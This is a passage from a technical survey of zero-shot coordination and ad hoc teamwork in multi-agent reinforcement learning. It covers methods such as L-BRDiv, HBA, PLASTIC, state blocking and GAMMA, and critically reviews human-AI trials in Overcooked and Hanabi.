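| **B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The minimum coverage set has four policies, one for each corner. Suppose the designer wants four pairs of agents and subtracts $\alpha$ times the sum of their cross-play scores. If each pair goes to a different corner, the total is $36 - 48\alpha$. If two pairs go to A and two go to B, the total is $40 - 40\alpha$, which is higher for every positive $\alpha$. The designer therefore ends up with duplicates and no partner that prefers C or D.

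L-BRDiv, Rahman and colleagues' method, replaces the subtraction with constraints. For each intended pair $(\pi^i, \pi^{-i})$ and every other pair $j$, it requires

$$J(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) \ge J(\pi^j, \pi^{-i}) + \tau \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) \ge J(\pi^i, \pi^{-j}) + \tau,$$

with a small positive margin $\tau$. The four corners pass, because even C and D earn 8 with their intended partners and at most 6 with others. Duplicates fail, because they do equally well with each other's partners. The program learns how heavily to weight each constraint, so the designer doesn't have to find a suitable $\alpha$.

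L-BRDiv found all four corners. In a three-action matrix game, it found all three policies, while LIPO and BRDiv found two. In a foraging game with six possible orders for collecting objects, it found five orders in three of four runs and four in the remaining run. The designer still has to choose the number of partners, and in larger games the full set may be too big to search.

### Varying the task

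Cross-environment cooperation, which Jha and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a single self-play agent on many tasks instead of many partners. If $\mathcal{M}$ is a distribution of tasks, such as randomly generated kitchens, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\big[J_m(\pi, \pi)\big],$$

where $J_m$ is the return in task $m$. According to Zhang and colleagues, this also made the agent better with unfamiliar partners. A likely reason is that a habit tied to one kitchen's layout is of little use in thousands of others.

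It does not remove conventions altogether. Zhang and colleagues put several such agents in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring with an onion, and some set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. In a simpler game, where two agents have to meet at one of two goals, self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents failed when the goals moved to new places. Cross-environment agents coped with this but did worse with new partners.

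Zhang and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches. They train six self-play agents on many tasks, save checkpoints from earlier in their training, and use all of these as partners to train a new agent on many tasks. The new agent also learns to predict the next state, which depends partly on what its partner will do. With new partners and new goal positions, it scored about twice as much as a cross-environment agent. Although it had never trained in the five standard Overcooked kitchens, it also had the best average cross-play score there, ahead of the single-kitchen methods that had trained in them.

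State blocking changes the task without building new kitchens. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, pick a state $\tilde{s}$ that came up in training and make partners lose points for getting close to it:

$$\tilde{R} = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) - \frac{\alpha}{\lVert s_{t+1} - \tilde{s} \rVert + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Mathematically this is a hidden reward, but the program chooses it automatically. A cook who has to avoid one part of the kitchen finds another way to do the job. The main agent trains half the time with copies of itself and half the time with such partners, and doesn't know which state they are avoiding. If blocking a state lowers the expected score a lot, as blocking the only plate dispenser would, the program gradually picks it less often.

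The benefit was largest in a game where four agents must spread out to four different goals, which they can do in $4! = 24$ ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own teams and 77 in cross-play. Fictitious Co-Play reached 236 in cross-play and state blocking 957. Kang and colleagues also compared cross-play scores in Overcooked:

| Training | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
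|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| Maximum entropy population | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| Cross-environment cooperation | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

State blocking scored highest in every kitchen, with a hundredth of the training steps that cross-environment cooperation used. Without the blocked partners, its score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38. But Kang and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each environment, and scores vary a lot between implementations. Ordinary self-play agents, for example, scored 138 in Forced Coordination in Gessler and colleagues' implementation and 10 in another.

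### Partners that nobody foresaw

All these methods assume that the training partners, or the habits that varied tasks produce, are close enough to the partners the agent will meet. Chirra and colleagues object that nobody knows how to build a population that covers the whole range of partners. A population can lack even basic strategies. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), a CoMeDi population never learned any strategy that used tomatoes, and agents trained with it did poorly with people. The paper's method trains a generative model on a population's games and draws new partners from the model, but a model trained on this population didn't produce any tomato strategies either.

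Minimum coverage sets address the objection in principle because they account for every possible partner, but the whole set can be found only in small games. In larger games, the designer has to guess which partners are likely and how much weight to give each. Simulated tests provide little evidence about whether the guess is right if the test partners were produced by the same methods as the training partners.

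Adding more partners can also make the second stage harder. In a game that Ni and colleagues use, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob gains a point for guessing the number, loses one for a wrong guess, or scores 0 by passing. He then learns the true number, and they play 16 rounds. There are 24 possible one-to-one codes. If all are equally likely, a Bob who never adapts loses half a point per guess on average, so he should always pass. A Bob who passes only on signals he hasn't yet seen can expect about 12 points. As the pool of Alices grew, a single best response increasingly learned a fixed policy, and it scored lower than an agent that first identified which kind of Alice it was facing.

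## Ad hoc teamwork: inferring who the partner is

If Bob knew which of the 24 codes Alice was using, he could guess correctly from the first round. But he has to work out the code from what she does, and much of the research on ad hoc teamwork is about how an agent can do this quickly enough to be useful.

Stone and colleagues, who started this research programme in 2010, compare a good ad hoc agent to someone with a toolbox. Its designer has to identify the situations it may face and find a good way to act in each, and the agent has to recognise which situation it is in. A football robot that joins a team without a goalkeeper should notice and go in goal. In their proposed test, the agent knows the task and the pool of possible teammates, but not which of them it has joined. The pool may be infinite, defined only by limits on what teammates can do, such as a top speed.

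### A list of partner types

The classic method gives the agent a list of partner types, each a hypothesis about the policy a partner follows. A type can be any program that takes the history so far and returns a probability for each action, including a program that learns. The agent starts with a prior probability $P(\theta)$ for each type $\theta$. After every move, it multiplies each type's probability by the probability that the type gave to that move, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

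$$P(\theta \mid h_t) = \frac{P(\theta)\prod_{k<t}\pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\prod_{k<t}\pi_{\theta'}(a_k \mid h_k)}.$$

Here $a_k$ is the partner's action at step $k$ and $h_k$ is the history before it.

Suppose a partner in a corridor goes right with probability 0.8 if it is of type A and 0.3 if it is of type B, and the agent considers the two types equally likely. After two moves to the right,

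$$P(A) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8^2}{0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.3^2} = \frac{0.64}{0.73} \approx 0.88.$$

The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected value. If it earns a point for matching the partner's next move, going right has an expected value of $0.88 \times 0.8 + 0.12 \times 0.3 \approx 0.74$, up from 0.55 before it saw the partner move.

In longer tasks the agent also has to plan ahead. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, call their method Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, or HBA. It combines John Harsanyi's idea of types with Richard Bellman's equation for planning over many steps. The value of action $a$ after history $h$ is

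$$E(a \mid h) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h_t)\sum_b \pi_\theta(b \mid h)\Big(R(s,a,b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} E(a' \mid h')\big]\Big),$$

where $b$ is the partner's action, $s$ is the current state, $R$ is the agent's reward and $h'$ is the history one step later. Because each type is a complete program, the agent can predict what its partner would do in situations that neither has met yet. But the weights $P(\theta \mid h_t)$ stay at their present values even when the agent looks several steps ahead. HBA therefore gives an action no credit for what it would reveal about the partner.

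### When the right type is missing

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA in level-based foraging, a grid game in which players have to stand next to food together to pick it up. Each player and each item of food has a level, and the players' levels must add up to at least the level of the food. HBA's list held four simple rules, such as "go to the closest food", for players who can see the whole grid. Its two teammates either saw only part of the grid or were learning programs, so none of the listed types was correct. HBA still earned more than twice as much per time step as three standard learning algorithms, and it completed about 83% of the tasks, compared with 73% to 75% for the others. A rough description of the partner was evidently good enough for this game. (Six people who played the same games completed all of them.)

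A high posterior doesn't mean that a type is correct, however. Suppose the partner in the corridor really goes right 60% of the time. After 60 moves to the right and 40 to the left, the odds of A against B are

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^{60}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right)^{40} \approx 6{,}200,$$

so the agent is 99.98% sure of type A and expects the partner to go right 80% of the time. The posterior only compares the listed types with each other. It gives no warning when all of them fit badly.

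The agent's beliefs can become wrong even when the list of types is complete. Suppose the partner tosses a coin before every move to decide whether to act as A or as B, and so goes right 55% of the time. On average, each move shifts the odds slightly towards B, and in the long run the agent becomes certain that the partner is B, which goes right only 30% of the time. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) compare three ways of updating beliefs and work out when each leads to correct beliefs. They also find that the choice of prior can affect payoffs long after the start.

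Their remedy for wrong types is a statistical test, run during the interaction, that checks whether a type could plausibly have produced the partner's actions. For example, the chance that Type A would go right 60 times or fewer in 100 moves is below one in 200,000, so such a test would reject it. An agent that has rejected every type still needs some model of its partner to plan with. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tried adding types that predict a partner's next action from what it did in similar situations, but these brought no significant gain in their hardest foraging test.

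Partners who change their behaviour cause another problem. One action that a type would never take reduces its probability to zero for good, even if the partner later switches to that type. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore tried replacing the product of probabilities with a weighted sum,

$$L(h_t \mid \theta) = \sum_{k<t} f(t-k)\,\pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k),$$

where $f$ gives recent actions more weight. When a foraging partner changed type every 10 to 20 steps, an agent using this sum did as well as one that always knew the current type.

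They also tried HBA on visitors to a science exhibition. In rock-paper-scissors, which 241 people played for 20 rounds at a time, HBA's winning rate was 54%, compared with 44% for a program that learned how often people chose each action. According to HBA's estimates, people changed type about every two and a half rounds. Because the game is competitive, the result is evidence about recognising behaviour, not about cooperating.

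### Learning the types from past teammates

Writing the list of types by hand is hard in a complex task. *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2016) presents PLASTIC, which builds the list from experience and developed from earlier work by Samuel Barrett and Peter Stone. One version, PLASTIC-Model, learns to predict the actions of each past team and uses the predictions for planning. When planning would take too long, PLASTIC-Policy instead learns one policy for each past team and has to choose the policy that suits the new team.

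PLASTIC changes its beliefs more cautiously than Bayes' rule does. If $w_\theta$ is the weight of past team $\theta$, each new action $a$ changes it to

$$w_\theta \leftarrow w_\theta\big(1 - \eta\,(1 - \pi_\theta(a \mid h))\big),$$

and the program then rescales the weights. With $\eta = 0.1$, for example, a model that gave the action no chance at all loses only 10% of its weight before rescaling. This is useful because a new team is never exactly like an old one, and a single surprise shouldn't rule out the closest match.

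Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC in two games. In pursuit, four predators have to surround a prey that moves at random on a grid whose opposite edges join up (Learning Agents Research Group, *Pursuit*). In half field offense, a part of simulated robot soccer, attackers try to score against a defence. The agent met more than 40 unknown teams in pursuit and seven in soccer. The teammates came from various independent developers, and Barrett and colleagues did nothing to make these teams resemble past ones, but PLASTIC still found similarities that let it adapt quickly. This makes the result unusually good evidence about adapting to real strangers.

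The size of the gain in soccer is harder to judge from individual games. In demonstration videos from the Learning Agents Research Group, the agent attacked alongside a teammate from the 2013 RoboCup team Cyrus. PLASTIC-Policy scored in six of ten attempts, and a single policy trained on data from all the past teams scored in two.

### Teams whose members come and go

Pursuit always has four predators, but teams in an office or on a road can gain or lose members at any moment. Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, study such open teams. Their agent has to judge how good each joint action is for a team of any size. Five agents with five actions each have $5^5 = 3{,}125$ joint actions, and the number changes whenever someone joins or leaves. Graph-based policy learning splits the joint value into a term for each agent and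 a term for each pair:

$$Q(s, a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_j Q_j(a_j \mid s) + \sum_{j<k} Q_{jk}(a_j, a_k \mid s).$$

For five agents this takes 25 individual and 250 pairwise values. If a teammate leaves, its terms drop out, and if a new one arrives, the same networks calculate its terms using a vector that summarises what the agent has seen it do.

Another network predicts the probability $p_j(a_j \mid s)$ of each teammate's next action. The agent, number $i$ in the team, chooses the action with the highest average

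$$\bar{Q}(a_i \mid s) = \sum_{a_{-i}} Q(s, a_i, a_{-i})\prod_{j \ne i} p_j(a_j \mid s),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the others. Thanks to the split, the program can work this out pair by pair without listing every joint action. In the experiments, agents that had trained in teams of up to three also adapted to teams of up to five.

The split into individual and pairwise terms cannot represent some rewards exactly. If a heavy item of food needs three players at once, no pair gains anything without the third player, so the agent has to approximate the reward.

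*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) extends the problem to teams in which a designer controls several members but not all. For example, one firm's cars can train together but must share the road with other firms' cars. Using several copies of a good solo ad hoc agent may not work. Suppose exactly one of three agents has to do a job, and the agent from outside does it with probability 1/3. If both controlled agents do the job, the team always fails, and if neither does, the team succeeds a third of the time. If they agree that only one of them will do it, the team succeeds two thirds of the time. The proposed method, POAM, trains the controlled agents together while each learns a summary of how its teammates behave. It earned higher rewards than the comparison methods in simple simulated worlds and in the video game StarCraft II.

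### Partner vectors and meta-learning

Newer methods often replace the list of types with a vector of numbers. A network called an encoder reads the agent's recent observations $o$ and actions $a$ and produces the vector $z_t$, which the policy takes as an extra input:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, z_t).$$

Partners who behave alike should get similar vectors, so the agent can treat a new partner as something between two old ones.

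LIAM (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021) trains the encoder together with a second network, the decoder, which learns to predict the partner's current observations and actions from $z_t$. The decoder can do this well only if $z_t$ contains useful information about the partner. After training, the agent runs without the decoder and needs only its own observations and actions.

Meta-learning means learning how to learn. Over many training runs with different partners, the program slowly adjusts the network's weights to maximise

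$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\left[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of training partners and the sum covers the agent's whole time with one partner. When the agent then meets a new partner, the weights stay fixed and only its memory changes. In the ten-round lever game, such a network could learn to copy the partner's last lever.

MeliBA, from *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), combines this with an approximate posterior. Its encoder outputs a range of plausible vectors, with separate parts for a partner's lasting character and its changing state. The policy receives the agent's uncertainty as input. Because training rewards the whole interaction, the agent can learn to take an action that lowers reward slightly now but reveals the partner's type. HBA's planning rule doesn't account for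 the value of that information.

A single best response with a memory has the same objective, so in principle it could learn all this too. But training may produce a policy that never adapts, as it did for Bob when there were many Alices. Having the network predict the partner trains it to remember the partner's past actions, even before remembering them improves its reward.

### How fast an agent can recognise its partner

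Ni and colleagues avoid the single best response by training several specialists. They first group the training partners by how well they play together. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two halves of pair $A$, and likewise for pair $B$, the similarity of the pairs is

$$s(A,B) = \frac{J(A_1,B_2) + J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2) + J(B_1,B_2)}.$$

Two pairs that score 200 in self-play and 180 after swapping partners have a similarity of 0.9. Each group gets its own best response and a network that predicts a partner's next task, such as fetching an onion. A general network is trained to make the same predictions across all the groups. During play, the agent uses the best response for the group whose predictions are closest to the general network's. Ni and colleagues call the approach theory of mind, the psychological term for reasoning about what others believe and intend.

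With ten training partners and ten held-out ones, this agent matched or beat a single best response in six of seven Overcooked kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. It did better when it based its choice on a longer stretch of play and reconsidered it more often. A long memory helps because these test partners keep the same strategy throughout. Ni and colleagues note that a shorter memory would make the agent more flexible with a partner who changes strategy. They also trained the held-out partners the same way as the training partners, so the test provides little evidence about how the agent would do with unfamiliar kinds of partner.

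In *RecBayes*, Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent can recognise a familiar team without seeing the full state or its teammates' actions. They record what the agent saw and did with each known combination of team and task, and train a recurrent network to identify the combination from these records. The agent then mixes the policies it learned for each combination, weighted by the network's probabilities. The test games were foraging and a version of pursuit, with up to 970,200 states, and the agent saw only a five-by-five area of squares. The table gives the average number of steps to finish when the agent knew neither the team nor the task, for the versions trained without a model of the environment.

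| Game and grid | Original teammate | Learned policy, told the team and task | RecBayes | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 7×7 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 12.0 | 168 |
| Pursuit, 7×7 | 12.6 | 10.7 | 16.8 | 209 |
| Foraging, 10×10 | 10.3 | 26.7 | 37.4 | 339 |
| Pursuit, 10×10 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 26.3 | 353 |

Ribeiro and colleagues rescale such results so that random actions score 0 and the original teammate scores 1. On this scale, RecBayes gets 0.92 in the larger foraging game, which they count as near-optimal, although it takes 3.6 times as many steps as the original teammate. Random play is so slow that a delay this large lowers the score only slightly. Even the policy that was given the team and task needed 26.7 steps, so much of the delay doesn't come from failing to recognize them.

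Recognition matters more when a wrong guess does more harm. In the larger pursuit game with a known team but an unknown task, RecBayes needed 79 steps on average, while the same kind of policy needed 18 when told the task. The network usually identified tasks faster than teams, so mistaking the task seems to do more damage while it lasts than mistaking the team. A good teammate finishes many of these games in about ten steps, which leaves little time to recover from a bad start.

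### Partners out of sight

An agent with a narrow view also loses track of its partner. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, give the agent a separate memory that learns to predict the partner's position and next actions. The true positions and actions are available during training, but the finished agent has to rely on its own view.

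The position estimate accounts for how far the partner could have moved. On an open grid, a partner last seen three steps ago is in one of at most 25 squares, but after ten steps it could be in any of 221. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that blocking the memory's influence on the agent's actions made little difference while the partner was in view, more after it had left, and less again after a long absence.

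In a cooking game where each cook sees a window of seven by seven squares, they tested the agent, called PIP, with 12 held-out partners:

| Kitchen | PIP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 249.0 | 165.5 |
| Hallway | 78.1 | 61.5 |
| Forced coordination | 25.4 | 24.0 |
| Ring | 125.8 | 77.3 |

The relative gain was largest on the ring, where a partner who is out of sight has few places to go. In forced coordination, the difference was well within the margin of error. PIP also trains with a better model of possible partners. In the open kitchen, this model alone raised the score from 163 to 182, the predictions alone raised it to 183, and the two together raised it to 249. In Yang and colleagues' trial with 66 people, participants scored highest with PIP and ranked it first more often than either of two other agents.

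### Partners who want something else

Some teammates may not share the agent's goal. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, study a game in which two agents each walk to one of five tiles and stay there. Each corner tile is worth either 1 point or nothing to each agent, and an agent gets the point only if both agents reach that corner. An agent that goes to the centre alone gets 0.2 points. A corner worth 1 point to the agent is therefore a better choice than the centre only if the partner is more than 20% likely to go there too.

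An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did badly when it had no corner in common with its partner. It chose the centre less than 30% of the time and otherwise waited in a corner that its partner had no reason to visit. Taylor-Davies and colleagues' method, GRILL, separates the choice of goal from the movements needed to reach it. It learns the movements by imitating other agents, because all agents walk to a corner in the same way, and uses reinforcement learning only to choose the goal. In a foraging game with three kinds of fruit, over 90% of GRILL's attempts were at goals that were both rewarding and achievable, though it missed some chances to cooperate.

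The same experiments varied how clearly each agent could see the other's goals. When the signal of those goals had little noise, adding a LIAM-style network that predicted the partner's actions raised returns in the foraging game by 5.5%. The gain was 95.2% with a lot of noise and 142.6% with no signal. Taylor-Davies and colleagues conclude that the network helps to the extent that it supplies information the agent can't observe directly.

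### Partners who also adapt

Most of these methods assume that the partner's policy stays the same while the agent studies it. If two agents start on different levers and each copies the other's last choice, they swap levers every round and never match, because each wrongly assumes that the other will repeat its last choice.

One answer is to treat the partner's way of learning as part of its type. Stone and colleagues describe a problem in which a teacher and a learner take turns to pull levers and share the winnings. The teacher knows what each lever pays on average. The learner can't reach the best lever and always pulls whichever of the other two has paid more on average so far. Suppose the best lever pays 0.9 on average. The second pays 1 point with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, but it paid nothing on its only pull so far. The third always pays 0.4, so the learner now prefers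 it. If each player has one pull left and the teacher takes the best lever, they can expect $0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3$. If the teacher pulls the second lever and it pays, the learner will switch to it, so they can expect

$$0.8 + (0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.4) = 1.52.$$

*Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) studies a pair of two-player settings in which the better-informed agent tries to steer its teammate towards the best joint outcome. In one of them, the better-informed agent is a teacher, who should give up a little reward to change what the learner believes.

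HBA can do something similar if its types react to the agent's actions. At the science exhibition, 186 people played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. HBA's list included types such as tit for tat, which repeats the other player's last move. In over 28% of its games, HBA and the person both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds. A learner that only tracked how people responded to its actions never reached this level of cooperation, although the two programs earned about the same on average.

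In both cases, the designer could largely predict how the partner would react. Such predictions are much harder when the partner is also trying to identify the agent, because each one's behaviour then depends on its beliefs about the other. Albrecht and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in certain games, players who reason this way cannot predict each other correctly while also playing optimally given their beliefs.

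## Playing with people in Hanabi and Overcooked

People also adapt while an agent is learning how they play. They learn its habits, get better at the game, test what it will do and sometimes pursue aims of their own. Some researchers prepare agents for this using records of human play. Others use only artificial partners and hope these vary enough to cover what people do.

### Three ways to use records of human play

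The simplest way is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to imitate recorded players. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains each recorded history $\tau$ with the action $a$ that the person took next, the clone is the policy that makes those actions most likely:

$$\pi_H = \arg\max_\pi \sum_{(\tau, a) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi(a \mid \tau).$$

A clone can be right about most moves and still play badly. If it makes an odd move 2% of the time, it has only a 55% chance of getting through 30 moves without one. After an odd move, it may face a situation missing from the records, where its next move is little better than a guess.

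A second way is to train an agent with the clone as its partner, so that it learns a best response to the clone, $\mathrm{BR}(\pi_H)$. The agent learns from the game's reward, so it can become better than the people in the records. But it also adapts to the clone's mistakes, which real people may not make.

The third way is to regularise towards human play. The agent maximises its reward minus a penalty for straying from the clone:

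$$J(\pi, \pi') - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tau_t)\,\|\,\pi_H(\cdot \mid \tau_t)\big)\right].$$

Here $\pi'$ is the training partner, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's action probabilities are from the clone's. For a single choice between actions with known values $Q$, the best policy is

$$\pi(a \mid \tau) \propto \pi_H(a \mid \tau)\, e^{Q(a \mid \tau)/\lambda}.$$

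Suppose Hanabi players hint at a certain card by rank 70% of the time and by colour 30% of the time, and the colour hint is worth 0.2 points more. The agent hints by colour 34% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 76% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$. It never takes an action that has zero probability under the clone, however much that action is worth.

### A cloned partner in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues compared the first two methods with self-play. They recorded pairs of people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, playing together. They kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen after dropping incomplete games and those that scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. They used half of the data to build a clone for training and the other half to build a human proxy bot for testing.

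Both networks took 64 hand-picked features as input, such as the relative position of the nearest onion. The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made a clone take a random action after three steps in the same place. When paired with themselves, most of the clones did about as well as an average person in three kitchens, but did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

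In most kitchens, an agent trained with the clone from the start let the clone do all the work, so Carroll and colleagues began with self-play and gradually switched to the clone. When paired with the proxy bot, the resulting agent scored far more than agents trained by self-play, which struggled to match even the clone's score. The partner model also mattered for a planning program, which did well when it had an exact model of the proxy bot but got stuck in loops when it planned with the clone instead.

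The trial with people had 60 participants, who all played the five kitchens in the same order, each with only one kind of agent. The agents had trained through self-play, together in a population of three, or with the clone. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead over the self-play agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

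That analysis leaves out 41 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see where it would break, since they knew it was an AI. When the uncooperative games are included, the p-value for the lead over self-play is 0.06. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how well agents play with people who are trying to cooperate, but Carroll and colleagues chose to do so after looking at the data.

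The lead was smaller with people than with the proxy bot. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learned to work around the self-play agents. In Cramped Room, such an agent kept taking the same route to the serving area even when someone was standing in the way, and people learned to move. The proxy bot can't learn like this, so tests with it understate how well an inflexible agent does with a person.

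It is less clear that the clone helped because it was human-like. Its erratic play may have helped simply by taking the agent into more situations, though Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely. A later experiment by Gessler and colleagues makes that explanation more plausible, because extra starting states alone closed much of the gap between self-play and cross-play.

### Trials without human data

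*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* tested whether a varied population of training partners could replace the clone. Its 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with different agents and earned 10 cents for every dish. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. Fictitious Co-Play agents delivered the most soups, and participants preferred them to every alternative, including a clone-trained agent.

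The games also suggest why. People stand still a lot, which most training partners never do, and use both pots about equally. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also used both pots, while the other agents strongly favoured one. In most kitchens it moved more of the time than the others, probably because it got blocked less often. One participant noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

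The rival agent's clone learned from half the data from only five human games per kitchen, which is very little for a network that has to represent people in general. The result therefore doesn't show that human data is useless.

All the artificial partners in that trial were trained to deliver soups, but people may have other goals. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) therefore trained an agent with partners that had hidden rewards, such as a preference for tomatoes. They prove that every fixed policy is part of an equilibrium under some hidden reward, so in principle the method can produce any partner who doesn't adapt.

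Their trial had 60 volunteers, split between five kitchens. The volunteers first played as they liked and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then played for the highest score. The hidden-reward agent ranked clearly higher than the others. In the scoring stage, it scored about the same as the others in two of the three onion-only kitchens and higher in Counter Circuit, where it was better at passing onions across the counter.

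A kitchen called Distant Tomato shows the difference most clearly. The cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away, so onion soup earns more. The other agents had trained with partners that cooked only onions. When a person started a tomato soup, these agents often added an onion and spoiled it, and they never added a tomato to the person's pot. The hidden-reward agent did so 1.4 times per game on average. With people who cooked onions it scored 340, and the others scored between 325 and 344, so learning to help with tomatoes had lowered its score little or not at all.

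Tests with human proxy bots alone would have missed the hidden-reward agent's advantage. The available clones could play only in the onion kitchens, and with them the agent did about as well as the maximum entropy method in two of the three kitchens. With a hand-written partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, it scored 278, while the other agents scored between 16 and 23.

Two newer methods also did well with people. Jha and colleagues report that cross-environment cooperation beat competing methods in scores and ratings. In Kang and colleagues' trial, 40 people each played 35 one-minute games, one for every combination of seven methods and five kitchens, without knowing which method they were playing with. State blocking had the highest score in every kitchen, ahead of cross-environment cooperation. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for how smoothly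 the two cooks worked together.

In each of these trials, the winning method came from the team that ran the trial. This need not mean that anyone was unfair, since researchers publish methods that work and know best how to tune their own, but it makes the rankings hard to combine. For example, Fictitious Co-Play won its own trial with 96 training partners, but came last of nine methods in Counter Circuit when another team later tested it with 24.

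### Whether human data still helps

That later trial, in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, gives the best evidence on whether human data is still worth collecting. Its method, GAMMA, uses a generative model in which an encoder turns a recorded game into a vector $z$ that describes a player's style, and a decoder predicts the player's actions from $z$ and the history. Any new $z$ gives a new partner, which may combine the styles of several recorded players. The recorded games can come from a population of agents, from people or from both.

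To combine them, the program first trains the model on 100,000 games between artificial agents and then adjusts it with a few dozen human games at most. It encodes the human games, averages their vectors to get $\bar z$, and draws new partners from

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(\bar z, I),$$

a normal distribution centred on human play. The agent thus practises mostly with partners whose style is close to a person's.

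The trial had 80 participants and two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a version of it that also has tomatoes, called Multi-strategy Counter. These are the average scores with people:

| Training partners | Human data | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | no | 26 | 34 |
| Generative model of that population | no | 58 | 65 |
| CoMeDi population | no | 57 | 27 |
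| Generative model of that population | no | 72 | 35 |
| Maximum entropy population | no | 76 | 64 |
| Generative model of that population | no | 81 | 88 |
| Clone | yes | 54 | 85 |
| Generative model of human games | yes | 60 | 78 |
| Generative model of the maximum entropy population, adjusted to human games | yes | 91 | 93 |

Without generative models, the clone-trained agent beat every population method in the kitchen with tomatoes but only one of the three in Counter Circuit. This is probably because people in the records cooked with tomatoes, so the clone did too, while populations may settle on a narrower range of recipes. The generative model of the maximum entropy population caught up with the clone (88 against 85) without any human data.

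Adding human games to that model raised the score by 10 points in Counter Circuit and by 5 in the other kitchen. Based on the published standard errors, the first gain is about 2.8 times its standard error and the second only about 1.2 times. Human data therefore seems to help in at least one kitchen, but much less than better populations did. Longer training may explain part of this gain, because agents trained with human data got 150 million training steps and the others got 100 million. The paper's text says the combined method scored 60% and 43% higher than the most competitive baselines, but the scores in its table give leads of 20% and 9%.

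Training on a small set of human games can also hurt performance. In an earlier round of the trial, one version of the combined method retrained the whole generative model on human games, and another retrained only the decoder. The fully retrained version scored 92 in Counter Circuit but only 34 in the kitchen with tomatoes, while the decoder-only version scored 83 and 104 respectively. The paper attributes the score of 34 to having too few human games for the tomato kitchen, which led the full model to fit those few players too closely.

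### Rules against learning in Hanabi

An Overcooked player can see what a partner is doing and work around it, but a Hanabi player who misreads one hint may lose a life. In its first test with people, other-play did better with 20 members of a board game club than a self-play bot did. The test did not directly compare other-play with a program that used hand-written rules.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. Participants played with an other-play agent and with SmartBot, without knowing which was which. SmartBot is the hand-written program that had crashed when paired with Bard and colleagues' learned agents. Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust, teamwork and how well they understood their partner.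 They generally viewed the learned agent negatively.

Other-play removes conventions that depend on particular colours, but it doesn't make the remaining ones easy for a person to understand. Its training doesn't reward an agent for being understood by someone who has never seen it play. SmartBot also follows conventions, but a person chose them, so other people may find them easier to guess.

### Regularising towards human play in Hanabi

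*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from human games instead. All three steps of its method use the trade-off between reward and staying close to human play.

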